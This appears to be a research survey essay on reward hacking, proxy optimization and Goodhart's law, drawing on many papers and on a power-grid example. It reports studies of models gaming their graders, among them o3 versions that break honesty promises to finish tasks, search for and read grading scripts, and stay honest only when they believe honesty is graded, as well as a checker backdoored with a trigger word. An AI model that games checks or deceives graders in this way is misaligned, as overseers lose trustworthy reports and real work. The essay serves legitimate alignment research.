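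The model also could not reuse these errors across tasks. Failing to handle one unusual input may get a program past the tests for one task, but it doesn't help on the next. For the task that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate tricks. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, largely on the same tasks, so the weak tests had missed existing errors and training had not taught the model new ones.

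Errors planted in a checker can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python," accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because it offered too little advantage over answering properly. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, the same two quantities as in the odds formula. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a check's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

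Zhang's result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and from tasks that take a few lines of code. A preregistered extension to 800 steps again found no growth in exploitation. The test was sensitive enough to make that convincing for one model family, but it could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points in the other. A stronger model might still find tricks that work everywhere when given longer tasks.

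### From choosing plans to training dispositions

Training, unlike discarding failed plans, changes the agent's *dispositions*, its tendencies to act in certain ways across many tasks, and the effects can build up. Suppose an agent tries a shortcut on 1% of tasks, and that shortcuts pass 90% of the time and honest attempts 50%. If the mix of passing attempts in each round sets the agent's tendencies for the next, the odds of a shortcut multiply by 1.8 every round. After eight rounds, shortcuts make up 53% of attempts, although the selection in each round was as mild as in the easy task above. If training also improves the agent's skill until honest attempts pass 90% of the time, shortcuts lose their advantage and their share stops growing.

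Real training methods don't follow this schedule exactly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behavior becomes during reinforcement learning from its starting frequency and its advantage under the reward. Write π for the fraction of attempts that show the behavior, and *g* for how much better those attempts score on average than the others, on GRPO's relative scale. Scores on that scale average zero within a group, so attempts with the behavior average (1 − π)*g* and attempts without it average −π*g*. Each kind of attempt influences training in proportion to its score and its frequency. The log of the odds therefore grows at a rate proportional to:

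*g* × π × (1 − π)

If *g* stays the same, the log-odds of a behavior found in 1% of attempts grow about 25 times more slowly than those of a behavior found in half of them. A rare shortcut may look harmless for a long time and then spread quickly. Training on another model's outputs can also affect how common the shortcut is at the start. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which six models were first trained on another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

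*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the three cases of the odds formula in a toy training run. The reward for an action depended only on its quality, not on whether it had an extra trait. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality, declined when the correlation was negative, and could not change in frequency if no available action had it.

A trained model can, however, carry a tendency into situations where it never earned a reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models played a game in which a familiar key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. When a developer picks from a list of plans, a plan that isn't on the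 list can't be chosen. But the result of training depends on how the model generalizes from the cases it practiced, which the odds formula doesn't account for.

### Turner's objections

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections in 2022 that apply here. One is that reward is a signal the training process uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it, not something the trained model pursues. A model that earned reward by fixing bugs may acquire a tendency to fix bugs without any idea of reward or any interest in getting more of it. It would then be a mistake to predict its behavior in a new situation by asking what would score highest there.

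Some arguments assume that an agent that plans will search for whichever plan its grader would rate highest, which would lead it to the grader's worst mistakes. Turner also objected to this assumption, replying that agents need not work this way. A cook who wants a good meal may taste the soup to check its progress, but has no reason to look for a soup that tastes fine and makes people ill. Similarly, an agent that cares about the result would consider a plan that only fools its own evaluation a failure.

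Neither objection affects the arithmetic for a developer who discards failed plans, because the developer does the selecting, whatever the agent's motives. The objections do count against assuming, as people often do without noticing, that a model will look for whatever passes because training rewards whatever passes. A grid agent with a settled habit of honest maintenance might never consider loosening the thresholds, even though this would improve its score. But Turner claims only that training need not produce models that pursue a grader's approval. Researchers can measure whether current training does.

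### Evidence on reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can earn high reward without representing reward. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This is hard to observe because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

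The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the style that their own grader supposedly likes, they are following the grader. Stating the preference in a prompt would be less informative, because a capable model may recognize the test and change its behavior. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and the company's leadership, respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

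They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. One task forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader they described rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. The models' preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leadership, so the rise wasn't just due to later models being better at acting on what they had read.

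The 87% is close to how often the late version of the model broke the promise before it had read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. It became mostly honest when told that the grader rewards honesty. This is still a serious problem, because that honesty depended on a belief about grading and might disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading honesty.

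These results answer Turner's first objection for this training run. Changing only the late version's beliefs about the grader and a competing authority changed what it did, so it had learned more than a habit that happened to earn reward. There is also some evidence on the objection about planning. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and in some runs they searched for the grading script and read it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. At least some models therefore consider what a grader will accept when they choose what to do.

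Training may favor reward-seeking over an honest habit that scores equally well because pleasing the grader is useful on every task, whereas a skill or a local trick earns reward on only a few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a single goal that applies in all contexts may be reinforced in more of them. *Physics of RL* quantifies this with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even when it starts out very rare, if the training tasks are diverse enough. This could also reconcile the o3 results with Zhang's, because an accidental error that passes one task's tests isn't useful across tasks. But Zhang's models were also far smaller, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

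Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, presents a way to test such explanations. Its method, trait selection decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The method is meant to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the debate with quantities researchers can compare, and to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

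The o3 finding may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The models differ in size and training data, and probably in how much reinforcement learning they received, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. It is also unclear how much reward-seeking survives the safety training that developers normally add. The method of Højmark and colleagues cannot distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that value it as a means to something else, and the two might behave very differently once nobody is grading them.

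How selection changes the share of harmful plans matters most for long tasks in realistic software environments, where honest success is often hard and a shortcut might damage something real. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found audits of the checks for such tasks but no studies of what happens when models train on the tasks.

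## How unmeasured quantities are traded away for measured ones

Selection can also do damage when no plan uses a shortcut. Suppose the grid utility has ten crew-weeks to divide between preventing ordinary outages, which it counts, and maintaining the equipment that would contain a rare regional blackout, which it doesn't. The plan with the fewest ordinary outages spends all ten weeks preventing them and none on maintenance. The simplest way selection pushes unmeasured quantities to extremes (conclusion B) is through measured and unmeasured work drawing on the same limited resources.

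### The multitask problem in economics

Economists first studied this problem in employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to performance pay. They answered that most jobs involve several tasks, and paying for one affects how much attention workers give the others. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory worker paid per item may make more items of lower quality or neglect the machines.

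In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the burden of work depends only on the worker's total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. If the employer pays for one task and cannot measure the other, the worker does best by putting every hour into the paid one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure, and the best contract may be a fixed wage.

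They also analyze two remedies that don't involve pay. An employer can restrict the other things a worker may do on company time, which matters most when the main job is hard to measure. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones.

For an AI agent, a weaker incentive means weaker selection on the success check. A fixed wage helps only if workers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, as a conscientious teacher would. Similarly, an AI agent under weak selection behaves much as its base distribution does, so weakening selection helps only if plans from that distribution already protect unmeasured things well enough.

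### A model of an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a similar model for AI systems that optimize a fixed score. A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each giving the amount of something people care about. True value is a continuous function that rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The score, or proxy, is also continuous and rises with each attribute it covers, but it covers only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. It ignores the rest, which the paper calls unmentioned attributes.

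The agent can reach only feasible states, which are those whose cost stays within a limit. A state's cost rises as any attribute increases, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value or grows without bound. There are no other assumptions about the agent's route.

One example is a content platform that cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being but can include only two in its score. When the system optimized revenue and engagement quality, true value rose at first, leveled off and then fell. Whichever two attributes the platform chose, it ended up worse off than when it started.

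### A worked example

The utility's crew-weeks give an example with two attributes: *x*, the weeks spent on outages, and *y*, the weeks spent on blackout protection, with *x* + *y* = 10. True value is ln *x* + ln *y*, and the proxy is ln *x*. The logarithms give both kinds of work diminishing returns, so going from one week to two adds as much value as going from four to eight. They also make true value fall without limit as the time spent on either kind approaches zero.

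The last column of the table gives the selection strength, in bits, needed to keep only plans with at least that row's value of *x*, assuming the base distribution spreads plans evenly over values of *x* from 0 to 10.

| *x* | *y* | Proxy | True value | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.3 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 | 6.6 |
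| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 | 13.3 |

Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 5, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a utility that tested its proxy in this range would correctly conclude that fewer outages meant a better grid. By *x* = 9, the true value has fallen back to its level at *x* = 1. Moving from 9.9 to 9.999 adds only 0.01 to the proxy and takes 4.6 off the true value. Each small gain in the proxy lowers the true value by 8 times as much at *x* = 9, 98 times as much at 9.9, and nearly 10,000 times as much at 9.999.

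Each extra bit of selection halves the time left for blackout protection, which lowers the true value by about 0.69, while the proxy gains less and less. A developer who watched only the proxy would see diminishing returns and might think further optimization was pointless but harmless.

Such early gains can occur in other cases too. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing a proxy weakly enough can lead to better results than an uninformed policy, even if the proxy carries very little information about what people want.

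### The theorem and why it holds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the agent's path settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the final plan kept more than the minimum blackout protection. Cutting that protection slightly would free some crew time, and using that time on outages would raise the proxy, so the plan could not have been the best one for the proxy.

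This result does not show that the final state is bad, since life at the floor might be quite tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions that make it bad:

- **Compactness.** Take any level of true value, *u*, and consider all the states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least *u*, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact for every *u*. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worth less than *u*.
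- **A low enough floor.** At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. How far depends on *u* and on the proxy.

If both conditions hold, fully optimizing the proxy eventually brings true value to *u* or below. Because *u* can be any number, the loss has no limit in principle, although a larger loss may require a lower floor. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Without it, an agent can maximize some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

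The proof extends the argument about cutting blackout protection. Among the states worth at least *u*, compactness ensures that one has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the agent could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy covers. This step requires a low floor so that the unmentioned attribute can still be lowered. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. An agent that keeps raising the proxy score toward its maximum eventually reaches a score this high, and its state is then also worth less than *u*.

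Diminishing returns are the most familiar way to satisfy compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained from slightly more of it, divided by the added cost. Compactness holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- True value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
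- The cost of adding to an attribute never drops below some positive minimum.

In the crew example, the sensitivity of outage work is 1/*x*, which shrinks as *x* grows. The example does not fit the theorem exactly, because logarithms are undefined at zero and below, but the same reasoning applies.

### When the assumptions fail

A floor can prevent the loss entirely. If a regulator required at least two weeks of blackout protection, the best-scoring plan would be *x* = 8 and *y* = 2. Its true value is 2.77, higher than the starting value of 2.20 at *x* = 1. With a floor of one week, the true value would be 2.20 again. But enforcing a floor usually means measuring what the proxy left out.

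In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a different example to show that the starting point also matters. True value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Optimizing the proxy always ends at about *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. True value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it starts with 2 of each.

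The second world uses only 8 of the 20 available units, so it has slack. The agent could raise *x* from 2 to 4 without reducing *y*, bringing the total to 6. After that, gaining the last 0.25 of *x* would mean giving up all of *y*. Slack postpones the trade-off, and an agent that stopped when the slack ran out would have done well. This may help explain why Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models wrote small programs that worked more often, and that the working programs were less often insecure. Earlier models may have been far from the point where making programs work more often would make them less secure.

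The harm also depends on how attributes combine in people's values. If true value in the crew example were *x* + *y*, it would be 10 for every split, and optimizing for outages would do no harm. The logarithmic version ranks plans by the product of *x* and *y*, so each kind of work is worth more when there is plenty of the other. The more two goods complement each other in this way, the worse it is to sacrifice one of them.

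The opposite is true when one good helps to *produce* the other. Suppose the grid could not keep outages low without well-maintained protective equipment, so that *x* could be at most twice *y*. The plan with the highest proxy would then be about *x* = 6.7 and *y* = 3.3, with a true value of 3.10, close to the maximum of 3.22. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that less of any attribute always frees resources for the others. Whether that holds for readable code and passing tests is an empirical question, because clear code takes time to write but also makes mistakes easier to find.

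If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the theorem no longer applies, but this removes only the conclusion that losses are *unlimited*. Neth points out that compactness rules out every true value function with a lower bound, because below that bound every state that meets the cost constraint counts as good enough, and those states extend without limit. He considers this restriction implausible. Compressing true value into a range from 0 to 1 does not change which states are better than others, so optimizing for *x* alone still leads to the same bad state. In Marklund and colleagues' model, true reward stays between −1 and 1, and strong optimization can still do worse than an uninformed policy.

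Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest possible true value has some unmentioned attribute above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, though it might still improve on the present. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Optimizing the proxy for long enough then makes things worse than they are now.

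Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once optimization drives the unmentioned attributes to their floors, the only remaining question is whether people would be worse off, and the condition is that they would be. It is still useful in practice, because we can ask of each unmeasured quantity whether people would be worse off if it fell to its floor. A grid with no blackout protection is clearly worse than today's, however few ordinary outages it has. A software team might accept a throwaway script that nobody could maintain, but not a payment system that nobody could maintain.

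These results describe where complete optimization ends, and a real system may stop long before that. They don't predict when the damage will come. That would require assumptions about how the agent moves through the possible states, which were deliberately left out of the theorem.

### Proxies that cover every attribute

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy may fail even if it includes everything that matters, because it can give the attributes the wrong relative importance. They call this a tradeoff proxy. Like true value, it rises whenever any attribute rises, but it may accept tradeoffs that people would reject.

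The result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the range of feasible attribute levels is bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to a true value of *η* or less if and only if some state on the frontier is worth *η* or less. Suppose a restaurant's agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its score rises with both. One such score is highest when the restaurant buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

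The theorem shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how often training would produce one requires a probability distribution over proxies, which their model lacks. Covering every attribute also guarantees that the agent moves toward the frontier, so it won't give up satisfaction on one attribute without gaining some on another. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state, compared with each alternative, is better on some attribute and worse on another. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural.

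In the crew example, if the proxy is *w* ln *x* + ln *y*, the best-scoring plan has *x* = 10*w*/(*w* + 1). Giving outages twice their correct weight leads to *x* = 6.7 and lowers the true value by only 0.12. To reach *x* = 9.9, where most of the damage begins, outages must get 99 times their correct weight. Including every quantity in the score, even with roughly correct weights, can therefore be much safer than measuring precisely but omitting one.

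*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or try to move on to a final one. The intermediate goal is useful only as a means to the final one. If the proxy rewards the intermediate goal even slightly, the best-scoring policy can be to stay there and collect that reward indefinitely.

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that are right about almost every state but badly wrong about a few. In a railroad example, two switches have four possible settings. The proxy matches people's judgments of three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. They prove that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, any test that allows a proxy to differ from people's judgments on even one state will accept some proxy with the worst possible result. These failures come from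 unusual states and do not depend on scarce resources.

### Remedies and what they require of the overseer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze several ways to avoid the loss, including forbidding the agent to change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes as people would with the omitted ones fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. But the agent must then hold steady many things that nobody has listed. The rule also blocks useful changes. For example, a utility that starts with one week on outages and nine on protection, with no slack, could not move even one day between them.

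Another remedy is to let a person watch the agent and switch it off. In the worst case, this doesn't help, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. To get a more useful result, the paper assumes that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it never destroys resources without using them to raise the proxy.

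With an efficient agent, the overseer can update the proxy as optimization proceeds. At each step, the overseer chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses. Small improvements in a proxy built from these attributes are real improvements. In the crew example, outage work has a sensitivity of 1 at *x* = 1 and protection has 0.11, so the overseer asks for fewer outages. At *x* = 5 the two sensitivities are equal, and the overseer stops. If the utility had started at *x* = 9, the overseer would have asked for more protection instead.

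Updating the proxy works only if the agent changes *x* slowly compared with the updates. If it goes from *x* = 1 to *x* = 9 before the next review, it passes the best plan and loses everything it gained. The agent also must not interfere with the overseer's ability to change the proxy.

Combining updates with the freeze gives the strongest guarantee. At each update, the overseer puts only the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy and holds all the others constant. True value then converges to its maximum, given compactness and some assumptions about the smoothness and curvature of value and cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both the updates and the freeze are hard to carry out.

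Neth's more basic objection is that the overseer must measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to true value. People use proxies precisely because they cannot do this. In his alternative, the overseer only has to judge whether things are getting better or worse overall. The overseer runs the best available proxy, stops when true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. This might never reach the best outcome, and true value could fall from the first step, but it limits the loss.

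An agent's objective can be updated continually without depending on one person's judgment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give feedback as they watch the agent act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn people's preferences from its surroundings. Their proof of catastrophe assumes an objective fixed in advance, and they do not establish when updating the objective would prevent catastrophe.

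Even judging whether things are getting better or worse can be hard. Neth notes that the effects of optimization may be delayed, and that true value may fall for unrelated reasons. On the grid, cutting blackout protection might change nothing visible for years, while the drop in ordinary outages would appear within weeks. An overseer who waited for visible harm would get no clear signal until a blackout happened.

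## Extremal Goodhart: when optimization leaves the range where a measure was reliable

When the grid utility moves crew time from blackout protection to outage prevention, it loses some protection in the first week. Other side effects appear suddenly. A type of plan can be harmless across the whole range people have tried and destructive just beyond it, in which case past records of the proxy and the true value contain no warning.

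### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gave this problem its name. His post *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes four ways that a proxy can fail when someone optimizes it:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the winner is usually less good than it looks.
- **Extremal.** Situations in which the proxy is extremely high may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track the goal.
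- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims learns which proxy is in use and manipulates it.

Basketball scouts who select for height could meet all four. The tallest candidate is usually not the best player, because skill matters too. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller makes the causal mistake, and a candidate who lies about their height is an adversary. The extremal case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. A pituitary disorder caused his height, and he needed leg braces to walk.

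Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two types. In *model insufficiency*, people fit a simple rule to a limited range of cases, such as a straight line to a curve that bends outside that range. In a *change of regime*, the rule is correct where people learned it, but a different process operates outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Graders that are trained models have a similar weakness. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

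### Harm that appears only at the extreme

Suppose a grid's power lines disconnect themselves when they carry too much current, and operators have always set the limit between 100% and 110% of a line's rated load. In the utility's records, higher settings go with fewer needless shutdowns and no damage, because the manufacturer rated the lines cautiously. An agent trying to minimize outages sets the limit to 180%. The lines almost never disconnect, but on a hot afternoon an overloaded line sags into a tree and starts a fire. The records were accurate, but they covered only settings between 100% and 110%, where this side effect did not occur.

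A proxy can also look good on average because the plans it misjudges are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. The score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature. It correlates positively with acceptability overall, but the hack scores highest. Keeping the highest-scoring of five attempts selects the hack about 10% of the time, and keeping the highest-scoring of 100 selects it about 87% of the time.

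Extremal Goodhart is different from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be partly luck. When the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, the top-scoring option is still the best choice on average, despite the luck. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regression to the mean therefore shouldn't count as Goodhart's law. A seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than one who is 6 feet 3 inches, so height predicts ability as well at the top of the range as in the middle. In an extremal failure, the top-scoring option may be the worst one available, and the remedy is to choose something less extreme.

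*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a mathematical example in which a proxy and a goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, but only points within a fixed distance of the center are feasible. Samples from the middle of the distribution would show the correlation without revealing this boundary. Sampling more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy improves both quantities at first. Eventually the search reaches the boundary, where raising the proxy further lowers the goal. With a correlation of 0.8 and a boundary five standard deviations out, the expected goal peaks at about 2.7, when the proxy is about 3.7, and falls to zero when the proxy reaches 5.

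### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends partly on the *tail* of its errors, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the proxy *U* is the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*, and that *V* and *X* are independent, so that how good a plan is reveals nothing about how wrong its score is. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected true value of a plan with proxy score *t* is:

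*t* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

When the two variances are equal, this is half of *t*, however high the score. Plans that score 10 are worth 5 on average, so optimizing harder keeps raising the expected value.

Large errors are much more common when the error is heavy-tailed. The table compares the two cases for a true value with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 as well.

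| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

The two proxies have the same correlation with the true value, about 0.71. Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed one is slightly better. Fewer than one plan in fifty scores above 3, so a developer who tested a few dozen plans would have little reason to prefer either proxy. At higher scores, the expected true value under heavy-tailed error falls back toward zero, the average for an unselected plan.

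The difference comes from how a very high score is most likely to arise. A plan could score 10 by combining a true value of 5 with an error of 5, or entirely through error. The normal density at a distance *x* from the mean is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2), which makes the even split about 70 billion times as likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with densities proportional to exp(−√|*x*|). With those densities, a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from the true value alone, or from the error alone, as from an even split. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score almost always comes from the error and so gives almost no information about the plan's true value.

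*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested this by simulating a developer who keeps the best of *N* attempts. With normal errors, true value never fell as *N* rose to 512, the largest number tested. With clearly heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell. With only mildly heavy tails, it did not fall, although the theory predicts that it would at some larger *N*. A test that finds no decline may therefore not have used a large enough *N*.

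Normally distributed scores can also cause a downturn if scores vary more among bad plans than among good ones, as with the unfamiliar software changes in the optimizer's curse example. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes problems whose answers are right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average by *d*, but the standard deviation of scores is larger for wrong answers by *s*. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly exp(*d*²/(2*s*²)) attempts. If *d* = 1, that is about 7 attempts for *s* = 0.5 and about 3,000 for *s* = 0.25.

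### Two theorems about independent errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns of the table. It models optimization as keeping only plans whose proxy score *U* = *V* + *X* is above a threshold *t*, then raising *t* without limit.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that:

- *X* and *V* are independent.
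- *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. Formally, for some *p* > 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) approaches zero as *t* grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of the selected plans returns to the average over all plans, E[*V*].

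Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It also assumes that *X* and *V* are independent and that *V* has a finite mean. In addition, *V* must have no upper limit, and P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) must approach zero as *t* grows, which means that an error above *t* becomes increasingly unlikely to exceed *t* + 1. Normally distributed errors meet this condition on the ratio. Under these assumptions, the expected true value of the selected plans grows without limit.

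Kwa and colleagues call the first result "catastrophic Goodhart," but the name is misleading because, under independence, selecting for *U* cannot push the expected true value below its average. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post about this work, pointed out that ending up no better than before optimizing is hardly a catastrophe. The writers replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting," in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that they were modeling regressional failure, and that extremal failure is probably more important overall.

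### Errors that depend on true value

The independence assumption fits the power lines poorly. The score includes the shutdowns that the 180% setting avoids but leaves out the risk of fire, so the setting's danger causes its large error.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which *V* is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre plans, with *V* between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true value. The paper gives the limit of the expected true value as 0, but it should be 1, because plans with *V* near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With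 either limit, harder optimization soon stops finding better plans. Removing the error from the scores of excellent plans has therefore eliminated the unlimited gains of Theorem 6.

When a proxy's errors depend on a plan's true value, optimizing the proxy can also lead to results much worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the errors have a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but heavier tails for worse plans. Optimizing the proxy in this case drives the expected true value down without limit.

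El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change a user's tastes. The proxy was a forecast of the user's satisfaction that underestimated this effect. Across candidate algorithms, the correlation between forecast and actual satisfaction was 0.8. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest forecast scored 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 in actual satisfaction. The highest actual satisfaction among the candidates was 56,539. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence because it is very simple.

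Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what can happen as the threshold rises:

| Type | What happens under strong selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and true value approaches its maximum | The true value has a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | The correlation among top scorers approaches zero, but true value still approaches its maximum | Independent normal errors |
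| Weak | Expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum | Independent heavy-tailed errors and a light-tailed true value |
| Strong | Expected true value falls to its minimum | Errors that are larger for worse plans |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" more broadly, for any case where further optimization reduces true value. Their definition would include the falling part of the heavy-tailed column above.

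Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied normal errors that depend on true value. Let *a* be the variance of the true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. At a high threshold *m*, the expected true value is about *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). They prove that this grows without limit whenever *a* is larger than *b*. Because *a* + *c* is the covariance between proxy and true value, a proxy that is positively correlated with true value on ordinary plans stays useful at every threshold in a jointly normal world. An extremal failure requires a departure from this pattern, such as a boundary, a change of regime or an unusual group of plans.

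In their example of strong Goodhart, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the true value is lower. Surprisingly, the true value falls to its minimum faster when the errors have a lighter tail. So the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how quickly optimization does harm.

Evidence about tails in real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two of these models, which are trained to score responses as people would. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot responses, and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, but both models are small by current standards, and no search could cover all possible inputs. Other researchers had already found that optimizing hard for a reward model's score reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the model's errors depend on quality.

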